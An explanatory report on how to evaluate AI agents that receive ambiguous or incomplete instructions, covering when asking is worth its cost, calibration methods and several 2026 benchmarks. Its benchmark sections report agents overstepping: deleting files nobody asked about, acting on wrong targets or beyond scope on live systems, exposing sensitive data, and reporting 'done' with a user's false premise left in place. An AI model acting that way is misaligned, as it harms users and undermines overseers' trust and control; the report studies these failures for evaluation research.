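- Could a competent observer with the agent's information have seen that there was another reading?
- Could the agent have asked, in time for the answer to be useful?

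In the three-block run, the agent's reading fitted the words. The context did not favour the striped block, and a listener who reasons about how people choose words would lean slightly towards the plain one. But anyone who looked at the table could see the ambiguity, so the verdict depends on whether the agent could have asked. If the speaker was there, there is a good case that it should have. The case isn't conclusive, because Goff said only that asking "may well be right", and a block is easy to move back. Working out how bad a wrong guess would have to be to make a question worthwhile takes a further calculation.

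If the test gave the agent no way to ask, it would be unfair to blame it for not asking. But the agent could still be wrong to act at all if the damage would be permanent, as with the folders.

The table applies the questions to five versions of the run. All five are failures.

| What happened | Was the agent at fault? |
|---|---|
| It moved the plain blue block with both in view and the speaker available | Arguable, because it could have asked |
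| It did the same, but nobody could answer a question | No, if the move was easy to undo |
| It did the same while the speaker was visibly pointing at the striped block | Yes, because the context excluded its reading |
| It moved the plain blue block while a box hid the striped one from its camera | Probably not, unless it had reason to look further |
| It moved the red block | Yes, because the reading did not fit the words |

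The English rule also requires the agent to have honestly understood the instruction the way it claims. A tester can't establish that a robot is honest, but can check whether its choice depended on the instruction and the context at all. The tester can repeat the run with the blocks swapped, and then with a clear hint that the speaker wants the striped one. If the robot takes the nearer blue block every time, its original choice is poor evidence of a reasonable reading.

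Knowing the right answer makes other answers look careless, so whoever judges the agent's mistake should not know which block was meant. The tester can show several people the instruction, the earlier conversation and the agent's camera image, then ask whether they would have moved the plain block, moved the striped block or asked for clarification. If most would have moved the plain block, the agent's mistake was reasonable. If most would have asked for clarification, the agent probably should have too.

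### Rules about losses and the measurement of ability

One objection to borrowing from these cases is that a court has to decide who pays for 400 tons of unwanted sugar, not how well the agent understands orders. The principal may lose for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's skill. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that agency law lets people act through agents while holding them to the consequences of that choice. On that view, a principal may have to bear a loss simply because it came from using an agent.

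*Majeed v. Weiss* supports the objection. Bertram thought Bonas was characteristically negligent but still held Weiss to the oil purchase, partly because Weiss had presented Bonas to the seller as his representative. That is a good reason to protect the seller, but it is irrelevant to whether Bonas could interpret a telegram.

The objection is right about the verdicts, and a tester should not copy them. The questions are still useful, because a tester interpreting a failure needs the same facts as a court allocating a loss: what the words allowed, what the agent could see and whether it could get an answer. These facts affect how hard the task was.

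The answers can't replace a success rate. Suppose two agents each receive the instruction 100 times, with only a faint hint that the speaker wants the striped block, and neither can ask. The first agent moves the striped block 50 times, and the second moves it 75 times. If a careful person could easily miss the hint, neither agent is at fault in any run, but the second is better at working out what the speaker meant. A finding of no fault means only that the agent met a minimum standard, so the tester should report it alongside intended success.

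### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should interpret unclear requests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. In conversation, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user too many questions. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, but ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

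The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should look for the most plausible reading and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. When Claude works on a long task on its own, waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, so the constitution suggests alternatives such as making choices clear and reversible.

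Under either set of rules, "I moved the plain blue block, but I can move the striped one if you meant that" would be a better response than "Done". The block would still be the wrong one, but the speaker would know what the agent had assumed and could correct it.

These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. They also let models judge when to ask, so a model can follow its developer's rules and still fail a test that expects a question every time. A tester comparing models from different companies should apply the same four questions to all of them. The tester should report separately whether each model followed its own developer's rules, and note which version applied at the time.

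## Crediting an agent that asks

A question takes the speaker's time, but it can keep the agent from acting on the wrong object. To score questions fairly, a tester has to work out when one is worth asking, because failing every unfinished run penalizes agents for asking, while rewarding every question teaches them to ask needlessly.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent's best candidate is the object the speaker meant, L the loss from acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. An agent that acts at once loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. An agent that asks pays c and then gets it right. Asking is better when

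(1 − p)L > c

In Frank and Goodman's model, a listener who hears "blue" gives the plain blue block a probability of p = 0.6. Suppose asking a question carries a loss of c = 1 and moving the wrong block carries a loss of L. If moving the wrong block would topple a tower and L is 10, guessing has an expected loss of 4, so the agent should ask. If the speaker can easily have the block moved back and L is only 2, guessing has an expected loss of 0.8, so the agent should act. Asking and guessing have the same expected loss when L = c/(1 − p), which is 2.5 here. Shredding the wrong one of two blue folders would probably carry a loss far above that.

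An answer doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. If the agent acts correctly with probability q after hearing it, asking is better only when (q − p)L > c. Suppose p is 0.6 and L is 3. A perfect answer would be worth 1.2, which is enough to justify the question, but if q is 0.9 the answer is worth only 0.9, which is not enough.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a comparison of this kind. They ran an agent from the same point in a conversation, several times with a particular question and several times without it. The question's value to that agent is the difference in average results, minus any penalty the task sets for asking. A small predictor learned these values, and the agent then asked when the best available question had a predicted value above zero.

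A question can reveal something about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals a preference but can't help with the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline can settle it. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing from either question. When the researchers selected training questions by how much the answers revealed, success on simulated airline customer service was 23.3 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent when they selected questions by how much the answers helped the agent decide.

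### Turning confidence into a decision to ask

The rule for deciding whether to ask depends on p, and a model's confidence can be badly wrong. An agent might put the probability that the plain block was meant at 0.95 when it should be 0.6. If the penalty for a mistake is 10, the agent expects to lose only 0.5 by guessing, so it acts without asking, although the real expected loss is 4.

In KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, the robot's language model gives a confidence for each possible action. The method uses conformal prediction, which draws on past cases, to decide how much confidence to require. The robot asks for help when more than one action remains plausible, as Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*.

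To set the threshold, the tester collects n example instructions with known targets. Each example gets a calibration score, which is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct option. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate ε, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th score as the cut-off q, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For a new instruction x, the prediction set contains every option y whose confidence f(y | x) is high enough:

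C(x) = { y : f(y | x) ≥ 1 − q }

With 19 examples and an error rate of 10 per cent, k is 18. If the 18th score is 0.65, the set keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.35. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plain blue block, 0.40 for the striped one and 0.05 for the red one. Both blue blocks stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the examples had been easier and the 18th score had been 0.50, only the plain block would have stayed, and the robot would have moved the wrong block without asking.

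The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking if the case comes from the same source as the examples. The chance that it is among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. In this example, the prediction set therefore contains the intended option at least 90 per cent of the time.

That guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80 per cent of instructions are clear and the set always contains the right object for them, it can miss the right object in half of the ambiguous ones and still reach 90 per cent. The average also includes runs in which the robot asks, so fewer than 90 per cent of its unprompted actions may be right. If the robot asks in 80 runs out of 100 and acts unprompted in the other 20, all ten misses could fall among those 20.

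The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the examples, for instance because every example scene had only one blue block. If someone guessed the example targets afterwards, the guarantee covers those guesses and not what the speakers meant. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the tester needs at least nine examples, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the set has to include everything.

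Conformal prediction also doesn't depend on L. It produces the same set whether the robot is about to move a block or shred a folder, unless the tester chooses a lower error rate for riskier tasks.

KnowNo's results came from the language models of 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Methods of this kind often get their confidence values from a model's output probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. A newer method, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), has the model write one number at every step for its confidence in the next action and another for how much the request leaves out. The agent asks when the second number reaches a threshold. This distinguishes a hard search through many similar shirts from a request for "a shirt" with no size or colour. The method needs only the model's text output, but it has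 no guarantee like KnowNo's.

### Credit for asking only when needed

Matsnev tested this approach on versions of WebShop, a simulated shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated household, in which half the tasks leave out something important. The main score is F1, with asking counted as a yes-or-no judgement that the task is underspecified. Among runs in which the agent asked a question, precision is the share with an underspecified task. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

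Averaged over five models, the two-number method's F1 on the household tasks was 73 per cent higher than that of a method with a single confidence number, and 36 per cent higher than that of a single-number method that also kept a record of its past confidence. But an agent that always asks, using no judgement, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 on these tasks, for an F1 of 0.67. Testers should report that figure next to an agent's own. F1 also does not measure what the agent asked or whether it then finished the task.

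Rana and colleagues' planner, SG-CoT, looks up objects and their relations in a structured description of the scene, and asks for clarification when it finds several matches or none. The researchers ran 400 simulated trials, 100 each with a duplicated target, a missing target, a vague instruction and a clear instruction. In the first three groups, the robot got credit for detecting the problem if it asked. In the fourth, it got credit only for carrying out the right actions. A trial counted as a success only if it ended in the right state.

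The table gives the researchers' results as percentages, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model. Inner Monologue is an older planner that they adapted for comparison.

| Trials | SG-CoT: detection | SG-CoT: success | Inner Monologue: detection | Inner Monologue: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated target | 77 | 51 | 70 | 62 |
| Missing target | 96 | 86 | 81 | 48 |
| Vague instruction | 99 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
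| All, including clear scenes | 80 | 78 | 76 | 68 |

Duplicated targets, the case most like the two blue blocks, were the hardest for SG-CoT. Rana and colleagues suggest this is because the robot can always pick one of the duplicates and carry on. SG-CoT asked about duplicates more often than Inner Monologue but completed fewer of those tasks. At least 26 of the 77 runs in which SG-CoT asked a question must have failed.

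If the bottom row is a plain average of the four groups, SG-CoT got credit for detection in only about 48 per cent of clear scenes, although it reached the right final state in about 77 per cent. Most likely, it often asked when it didn't need to and then did the right thing. A tester who looked only at the ambiguous scenes would miss these unnecessary questions.

### What the questions find out

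An agent can correctly recognise that it should ask and still ask about the wrong thing. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed or blurred details in each of 750 programming tasks in three ways, making 2,250 test cases. They measure recall, which is the fraction of the missing facts that the agent recovers by asking, and the average turn of the conversation in which it recovers them.

The average turn is misleading on its own because it leaves out facts the agent never recovered. The coding agent Aider, running on GPT-5, had an average turn of 1.58, which looks quicker than Claude Opus 4.1's 1.90. But Aider recovered 39.6 per cent of the missing facts, while Claude recovered 93.0 per cent.

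To combine the two measures, Li and colleagues score a fact recovered in turn t as 1/log₂(t + 1) and a fact never recovered as zero. Suppose three facts are missing, and the agent recovers one in the first turn, one in the second and never asks about the third. Its score is the average, (1 + 0.63 + 0)/3, or about 0.54. An agent can still score higher by putting ten questions into one long message, since that counts as a single turn however long the user takes to answer.

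Huang and colleagues' results show why a tester should also keep the rate of asking separate from judgement accuracy. IN3, one of their benchmarks, mixes vague and clear instructions. The rate of asking is the share of vague instructions that the agent asks about, while judgement accuracy also counts whether it goes ahead on the clear ones. If a test has 80 vague and 20 clear instructions, an agent that always asks has a perfect rate of asking but an accuracy of 80 per cent. An agent that asks about 70 of the vague instructions and 2 of the clear ones has a lower rate of asking, 87.5 per cent, but a higher accuracy, 88 per cent.

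Accurate judgement doesn't ensure that the agent learns what it needs, either. The trained agent judged 84.0 per cent of the IN3 instructions correctly but recovered only 67.6 per cent of the missing details, weighted by importance. Among the competing methods, INTENT-SIM judged more instructions correctly than ReAct (73.1 against 71.0 per cent) but recovered a smaller share of the details (58.7 against 59.6 per cent).

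An agent can also reach the correct final answer without asking every question it should have. On AskMind, a set of problems with missing information, the same agent gave the right answer in 48.4 per cent of tasks but resolved every missing point in only 34.9 per cent, so in at least 13.5 per cent of tasks it was right without establishing everything it was supposed to. All these results come from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and simulated users, so they are better evidence about the measures than about the best agents of late 2026.

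### Missing objects and false premises

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* gives the example "Pick up the red mug on the table". If there is no red mug, the instruction has no candidates and every available object has p = 0, so under the cost rule the agent should speak up whenever a wrong action would be worse than a question. Saying that there is no such mug should earn the same credit as asking a question, but a test that checks only for question marks would give it none.

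The best response depends on what the agent can see. If there is no red mug on the table but there is one on the shelf, asking "Do you mean the one on the shelf?" is more useful than only reporting that the mug is missing. If the agent's view of the table is partly blocked, it should look again before saying that the mug isn't there.

In SG-CoT's trials, the planner recognised 96 per cent of missing targets but only 77 per cent of duplicated ones. A single figure for "ambiguity detection" would combine the two rates, so an agent could look good at resolving references when it is mainly good at noticing that nothing matches.

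A false premise can be about something other than whether an object exists. Someone might ask an agent to open a window that is already open, or base a question on a mistaken fact. On AskOverconfidence, which tests false premises in questions, Huang and colleagues' agent answered 61.3 per cent of tasks correctly but identified and corrected every false premise in only 51.5 per cent. In some tasks, therefore, it gave the user a correct answer but left a mistaken belief uncorrected. Whether that matters depends on the task, but a robot that finds the window already open and reports only "done" leaves the user thinking it was shut.

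### Agents that have no way to ask

Some agents can't ask questions, and their results show how much a final score can depend on asking. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone-controlling agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with four levels of instruction. A detailed instruction gives every requirement and the steps to follow. A standard one gives the requirements without the steps. An incomplete one names the main item but leaves out some choices, and an ambiguous one doesn't name the item.

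In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. An incomplete version of the instruction asks only for a Filet-O-Fish meal, and an ambiguous version asks for a hamburger meal. An agent that orders the right sandwich and drink but doesn't remove the ice meets two of the three requirements and still fails the task.

Two agents that couldn't ask, AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, completed none of the ambiguous tasks, although AutoGLM completed 65.2 per cent of the detailed ones. Some agents completed no tasks at the less clear levels but still met many of the individual requirements, which Sun and colleagues attribute to guessing from general knowledge. Partial credit made these agents look fairly capable even though no user would have received what they wanted.

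In their test, Sun and colleagues make guessing especially unlikely to work by setting the user's preference to something other than the app's default whenever an instruction might leave out a choice. If the app offers ordinary Coke first, the user wants Coke Zero. Agents can't succeed by accepting whatever the app suggests, so this is a good test of whether they obtain information. It doesn't measure how often guessing fails in ordinary use, where many people do want the default.

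A small follow-up supports the claim that the questions mattered. Fairy, an agent that can ask questions, had completed some tasks despite incomplete instructions. Sun and colleagues reran those tasks with questions turned off, and Fairy completed none of them and met 23.8 per cent of the requirements. Choosing only completed tasks tends to exaggerate such a drop, because a rerun cannot do better, but a fall from 100 per cent to zero is too large for this selection to be the main cause.

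Being able to ask didn't mean that agents asked enough. Fairy's better version recovered only 17.7 per cent of the missing information, and a Qwen3-VL agent recovered 2.4 per cent. The Qwen agent nevertheless scored 88.9 per cent for following the rules of good questioning, since an agent that hardly speaks rarely asks a bad question. Under those rules, an agent should not:

- ask for something the user has already said;
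- ask about choices that the user left to it;
- tell the user to choose without giving any options;
- ask permission for trivial steps, such as pressing a button.

### Scoring questions that nobody answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, had to decide how to treat runs in which an agent asked a question but got no reply. They built 48 computer tasks, 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. Each of the other six omits or makes ambiguous the goal, the context (the files, sources and other working details the agent needs) or the constraints (the limits on what the agent may do).

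One task is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the user tells the agent where the file is and what it mustn't do, but doesn't say what to do with the file.

The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model context and tools and runs its actions. Running every combination three times gave 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, each limited to 300 seconds.

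A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the full version's constraints. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. The last column shows the estimated success rate if somebody had answered the agents' questions. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the instruction | Complete | Compliant | Success | Estimated success with answers |
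|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents mostly failed to finish without a clear goal. They used the most tokens (the units of text that models process) when the context was unclear, averaging about 174,000 per run, compared with 107,000 with full instructions. Without clear constraints, they usually finished the work but broke the rules.

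To produce the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. If J is the observed result (1 or 0), C is 1 when the agent asked and 0 otherwise, and F is the average over the three full runs, then the new result is

(1 − C)J + CF

Suppose an agent fails all three runs of a task but asks a question in one of them, and it passes two of the three full runs. The run with the question now scores 2/3 instead of 0, which raises the average over the three failed runs from 0 to 0.22.

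Every run in which the agent asks a question now scores the same as a full one, which gives agents credit for asking without penalising them for the missing reply. The whole gap between 36.6 and 76.5 per cent for missing goals therefore comes from runs in which the agent never asked, so it measures how much agents lost by not asking.

The estimate is generous in several ways. It assumes that any question, even a narrow one about a file name, brings back everything the instruction left out, and that the agent then does as well as if it had known this from the start. It also leaves out the time and effort the exchange takes. If an agent opens a forbidden file and then asks a question, the violation no longer counts, because the agent's score is replaced. The estimate can also lower a score, because an agent that asked, carried on and succeeded gets its average on the full task instead of its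 actual score.

Crediting questions changes which systems look best. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs with unclear instructions, compared with averages of 8.5 to 10.7 per cent for the other three harnesses. Crediting those questions moved NullClaw's success rate from 2.3 percentage points below that of the Codex harness to 6.4 points above it. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so a tester who changes the harness may also change how often the agent asks.

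Success on full instructions was a poor predictor of success on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on full instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five models on unclear ones, at 17.0 and 13.6 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first on unclear instructions, at 24.8 per cent. It also had the highest rate of succeeding at least once in three tries, at 39.9 per cent, but it succeeded in all three tries in 11.0 per cent of cases, compared with 12.3 per cent for GLM-5.3.

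### Failing a rule that nobody stated

When the instruction left out the constraints, no run succeeded, because every agent that finished the task had broken a rule it hadn't received. One task shows why the agent shouldn't be blamed for all of these failures.

The agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full instruction forbids opening protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private information and credentials. The version without constraints removes the ban and the warnings. Its tool descriptions list "the readiness profile" and "the complete validation packet" for the task, and its instruction tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that does so breaks the ban in the full instruction and fails.

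This agent is not at fault by the four questions for judging a mistaken reading. Its reading fits the words and the context supports it. A competent person with the same information would have little reason to suspect a ban. Asking might have helped, but an agent rarely has a reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that the rule exists. Agents asked in only about 4 per cent of these runs, based on the estimated gain of 3.2 percentage points and assuming the tasks were of typical difficulty.

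The zero is still useful as a measure of what happens when users leave out their constraints. Across the 33 tasks that one combination of model and harness attempted, the agent exposed sensitive data in 0 of 99 runs with full instructions, but in 56 runs with ambiguous constraints and 98 with missing ones. These results matter to any organisation deciding whether to write its rules down. But the zero doesn't measure how careful the agent is, because the scheduling instruction removed a rule and also encouraged the agent to break it. The guidelines for writing this version allowed such encouragement, so other tasks may have the same problem. A version that removed the rule and added nothing would be a better test.

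A tester can sometimes fairly fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody stated, if the rule is common knowledge or something the agent could see pointed to it. A waiter should know not to serve raw filet mignon, and an agent that sees a tool described as exporting credentials should hesitate to use it for scheduling a meeting. The people who judge whether a mistaken reading was reasonable can also judge whether the agent should have known the rule. If most of them would have done what the agent did, the tester should attribute the failure to the instruction.

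### What a simulated user gives away

Most tests that answer an agent's questions use a user simulator, a program or model that is given the intended task and replies to the agent. This removes the need to have a person available for every run, but the simulator's replies can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

A simulator can reveal more than the agent asked for. In SG-CoT's trials, the robot had to label each question with a type of ambiguity. The simulator gave it the missing target if the label was right and ended the trial if it was wrong. A robot that asked a useless question with the right label would still have learned the answer. The success rate shows whether the robot could identify the type of ambiguity, but it is weak evidence that a person could have understood its questions.

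A refusal to answer can also reveal that an instruction is complete. When it is, AmbiBench's simulator tells the agent to decide for itself. When the instruction is incomplete or ambiguous, the simulator gives the missing values or says that the user has no preference. An agent could learn to ask one question at the start of every task and use the type of reply to tell whether anything was missing. Sun and colleagues count needless questions as violations, but these violations don't affect the success rate.

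Simulators built on language models can also be inconsistent. Sun and colleagues, who used GPT-5, acknowledge that theirs may invent details or contradict itself. If the simulator answers "the striped one" in one run and "either is fine" in another, the agent's score depends partly on luck. Li and colleagues avoided this by giving each ClarEval task a fixed script that matches the subject of a question to a prepared answer, but a script may have no answer to a sensible question that its writers didn't expect.

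Two checks would catch many of these problems. The first is to ask the simulator the same question in several wordings and compare its answers with the recorded target. The second is to run a simple agent that says only "Can you tell me more?" in every task. If this agent does nearly as well as agents that ask precise questions, the simulator reveals too much.

The simulator should also have only the information the speaker would have. If a box hides one of the blue blocks from the speaker, a simulator given a view of the whole table might describe a difference between the blocks that a real speaker couldn't have noticed.

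### Asking the speaker to confirm

An agent can ask an open question, "Which blue block do you mean?", or point to the plain block and ask, "Is it this one?" With two candidates, the answer to either question identifies the block, because "no" leaves only the striped one. With more candidates, confirming them one at a time can take longer. If three blocks have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the intended one, an agent that starts with the most likely block needs 1.5 questions on average, while one open question may be enough.

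Confirmation has an advantage when the agent doesn't know the instruction is ambiguous. If a box hides the striped block from the robot, the robot sees only one blue block and has no reason to ask which one the speaker means. But if it points to the plain block before moving it, the speaker can say no.

When the agent asks, it should point to the object or show a picture of it, as it should when asking the speaker to accept a finished result. Otherwise, a speaker who means the striped blue block will say "yes" to "Shall I move the blue block?" even if the agent means a different one. Some people will approve the wrong object even when the agent shows it to them, so a tester should measure how often that happens.

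Confirming every action would soon become tiresome, so an agent should ask only when the expected harm of a mistake outweighs the nuisance of asking. If it is 99 per cent sure, a mistake would have to be more than 100 times as bad as a question to justify asking. The agent would then move most blocks without asking, but would probably ask before shredding a folder.

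## Measuring actions on the wrong object

Suppose two agents each move the right block in 60 of 100 runs. In the other 40, one agent asks which block the speaker means, and the other moves the wrong block. If a run ends when the agent asks a question, both agents have a success rate of 60 per cent. But if we assign a loss of 1 to a question and 10 to a wrong action, the asking agent's average loss is 0.4 and the guessing agent's is 4.

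To calculate this for any set of outcomes, let nₖ be the number of runs that end in outcome k, Lₖ the loss from that outcome, and N the total number of runs. Then

average loss = Σ nₖLₖ / N

An agent can have a higher success rate and still do more damage. One that moves the right block in 80 runs and the wrong block in 20 has an average loss of 2, five times that of the asking agent. It has the lower average loss only if the loss from a wrong action is less than twice the loss from a question.

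These results depend on the weights, so a tester should publish the count for each outcome as well as the average. Readers can then apply their own weights. The tester should also separately count runs in which the agent stops without saying anything. These runs damage nothing, but the speaker may not find out for some time that the work wasn't done.

### Comparing the scene before and after

To count wrong-object actions, the tester has to know everything the agent changed, not just whether it moved the striped block. The tester can record the whole scene before and after the run, then compare the changes with lists of the objects that should change and those that must not.

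*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) uses this method in UnderSpecBench, a benchmark with 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. An agent might have to delete an old branch of a project, roll back a release or silence an alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval.

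Comparing the states before and after a task can miss some actions. If an agent picks up the plain block and puts it back, the final scene looks untouched. UnderSpecBench therefore also uses command logs and records of what the agent did to each service. Reading a private file changes nothing either. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared files before and after to find those that a coding agent had created, changed or deleted without being asked, but needed a language model to go through the logs for files the agent had read unnecessarily.

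An evaluator using this comparison can also blame an agent for changes it didn't choose to make, because running a program often leaves new files behind. Do and colleagues filtered out these files and checked other doubtful cases by hand. In their file-management tasks, GPT-5 deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete in 24.0 per cent of runs with one harness and 16.5 per cent with another. It made no unrequested deletions with either harness when the task was to write code.

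### What UnderSpecBench counts

For each run, UnderSpecBench records three yes-or-no results. I is 1 if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object. W is 1 if it acted on any other object (a "wrong target"). O is 1 if it did more than the task required ("overscope"), for instance by using a command that deletes a whole directory to remove one file. Then

safe success = I(1 − W)(1 − O)

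overstep = 1 − (1 − W)(1 − O)

An overstep is therefore a wrong target, overscope or both. If all three results are 0, the agent took no action that the benchmark detects. A language model then classifies the agent's last message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan or a dry run. A human annotator agreed with 85 of 100 such classifications and found seven others too unclear to label.

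Each task comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 instructions. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two levels of stakes. Instructions that are clearest about the target give its full, unique name, while vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects. The high-stakes wordings place the same operation on a shared or live system. The environment and the correct action stay the same across each task's wordings, so differences in results come from the instruction.

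### What happened when the target was unclear

The table combines the results for all five systems that Ji and colleagues tested. The first column of figures shows percentages of all runs, and the other three show percentages of the runs in which the agent acted.

| Wording | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 70.9 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
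| Least clear target | 59.5 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Clearest action | 72.3 | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Least clear action | 58.5 | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Low stakes | 65.5 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| High stakes | 64.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

Agents acted only slightly less often when the target was least clear, but when they did act, they usually chose the wrong one. The share of all runs with a wrong target, found by multiplying the columns, rose from about 7 to about 45 per cent. A vague description of the action did less harm. According to Ji and colleagues, agents could often recover from it if they knew exactly which object the action concerned.

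Raising the stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted, and none of the five became much more cautious. By the cost rule for asking, they should have acted less often on a live system. However, only the wording changed, so an agent that looked around the container would have found the same files and services either way. The stakes also had just two levels, while the target and the action had four.

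The type of task mattered more. Overscope occurred in 14.4 per cent of runs on tasks such as managing work items, 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic, and 77.2 per cent of runs on infrastructure and monitoring. The last two groups involve shared controls, so a change meant for one service can affect others.

### What the headline figure is a share of

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports in its abstract that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs violated at least one boundary. According to the introduction, those percentages include only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

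The next table gives the results for each combination of harness and model. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all runs. The average loss, which is not in the paper, gives an overstep a weight of 10 and any run in which the agent didn't act a weight of 1, as in the opening example.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Wrong target | Asked | Overstep, if it acted | Average loss |
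|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 44.5 | 56 | 3.2 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 38.3 | 58 | 3.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 20.3 | 10.5 | 56 | 3.6 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 31.8 | 68 | 3.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 1.7 | 56 | 4.8 |

DeepSeek-v4 overstepped far more often than Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, because it acted in 83 per cent of its runs and Haiku in only 48 per cent. The two look equally careful if we count only the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek has the highest rate of safe success and the highest average loss. With these weights, it beats Haiku in Claude Code only if an overstep is less than about 1.8 times as bad as not acting.

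Haiku in Claude Code overstepped in 27.0 per cent of runs but acted on the wrong target in only 13.1 per cent. In the other oversteps, it acted on the right target but did too much. The wrong-target column is therefore the better measure of mistaken references.

The paper also has a column for runs in which none of the three results was 1, with figures from 38.3 to 69.2 per cent. These figures don't fit the paper's definition, because adding them to the safe successes and oversteps gives totals well above 100 per cent. Subtracting safe successes and oversteps from 100 per cent gives 17 to 52 per cent, which matches the action rates that Ji and colleagues report elsewhere.

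### Who asked, and whether it helped

How often an agent asked depended heavily on the model, and also on the harness. Haiku asked in 38.3 per cent of runs in OpenCode and 44.5 per cent in Claude Code, while DeepSeek hardly ever asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the Codex harness gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this.

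They recommend choosing a harness with such a feature. Their results are less encouraging for Codex-5.1-mini, which overstepped about equally often in both harnesses (32.6 and 32.2 per cent) and had fewer safe successes in the one where it asked more questions. The extra questions seem to have replaced dry runs and correct actions rather than mistakes. Since a question ended the run, the test can't show how many of those tasks the agent would have completed if its question had been answered.

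Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, but the rate did not rise steadily as the action became less clear. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2 per cent of runs with the clearest action, 63.1 per cent at the third level and 49.6 per cent at the vaguest. An agent that sees four old branches can easily ask which one to delete, but it is harder to know what to ask when the requested action is vague.

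### One correct action, and older models

UnderSpecBench accepts only one safe action for each task. When the user asks an agent to delete "the old one", the correct target is the object named in the clear version of the instruction, even if several others fit the phrase equally well. An agent choosing at random among four candidates would be wrong 75 per cent of the time, which is close to the reported wrong-target rate of 75.1 per cent. The rate therefore measures the risk of letting an agent act on such an instruction. It doesn't show whether the agent overlooked a clue or made an excusable guess.

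Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may sometimes mark an agent's defensible action as wrong. They also note that a real company would have approval steps and background knowledge that the containers lack, so the rates don't predict how often accidents will happen at work.

The models are also behind the best of late 2026, and two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small. Ji and colleagues give no results for newer models. The closest comparison is a different test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That test put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely.

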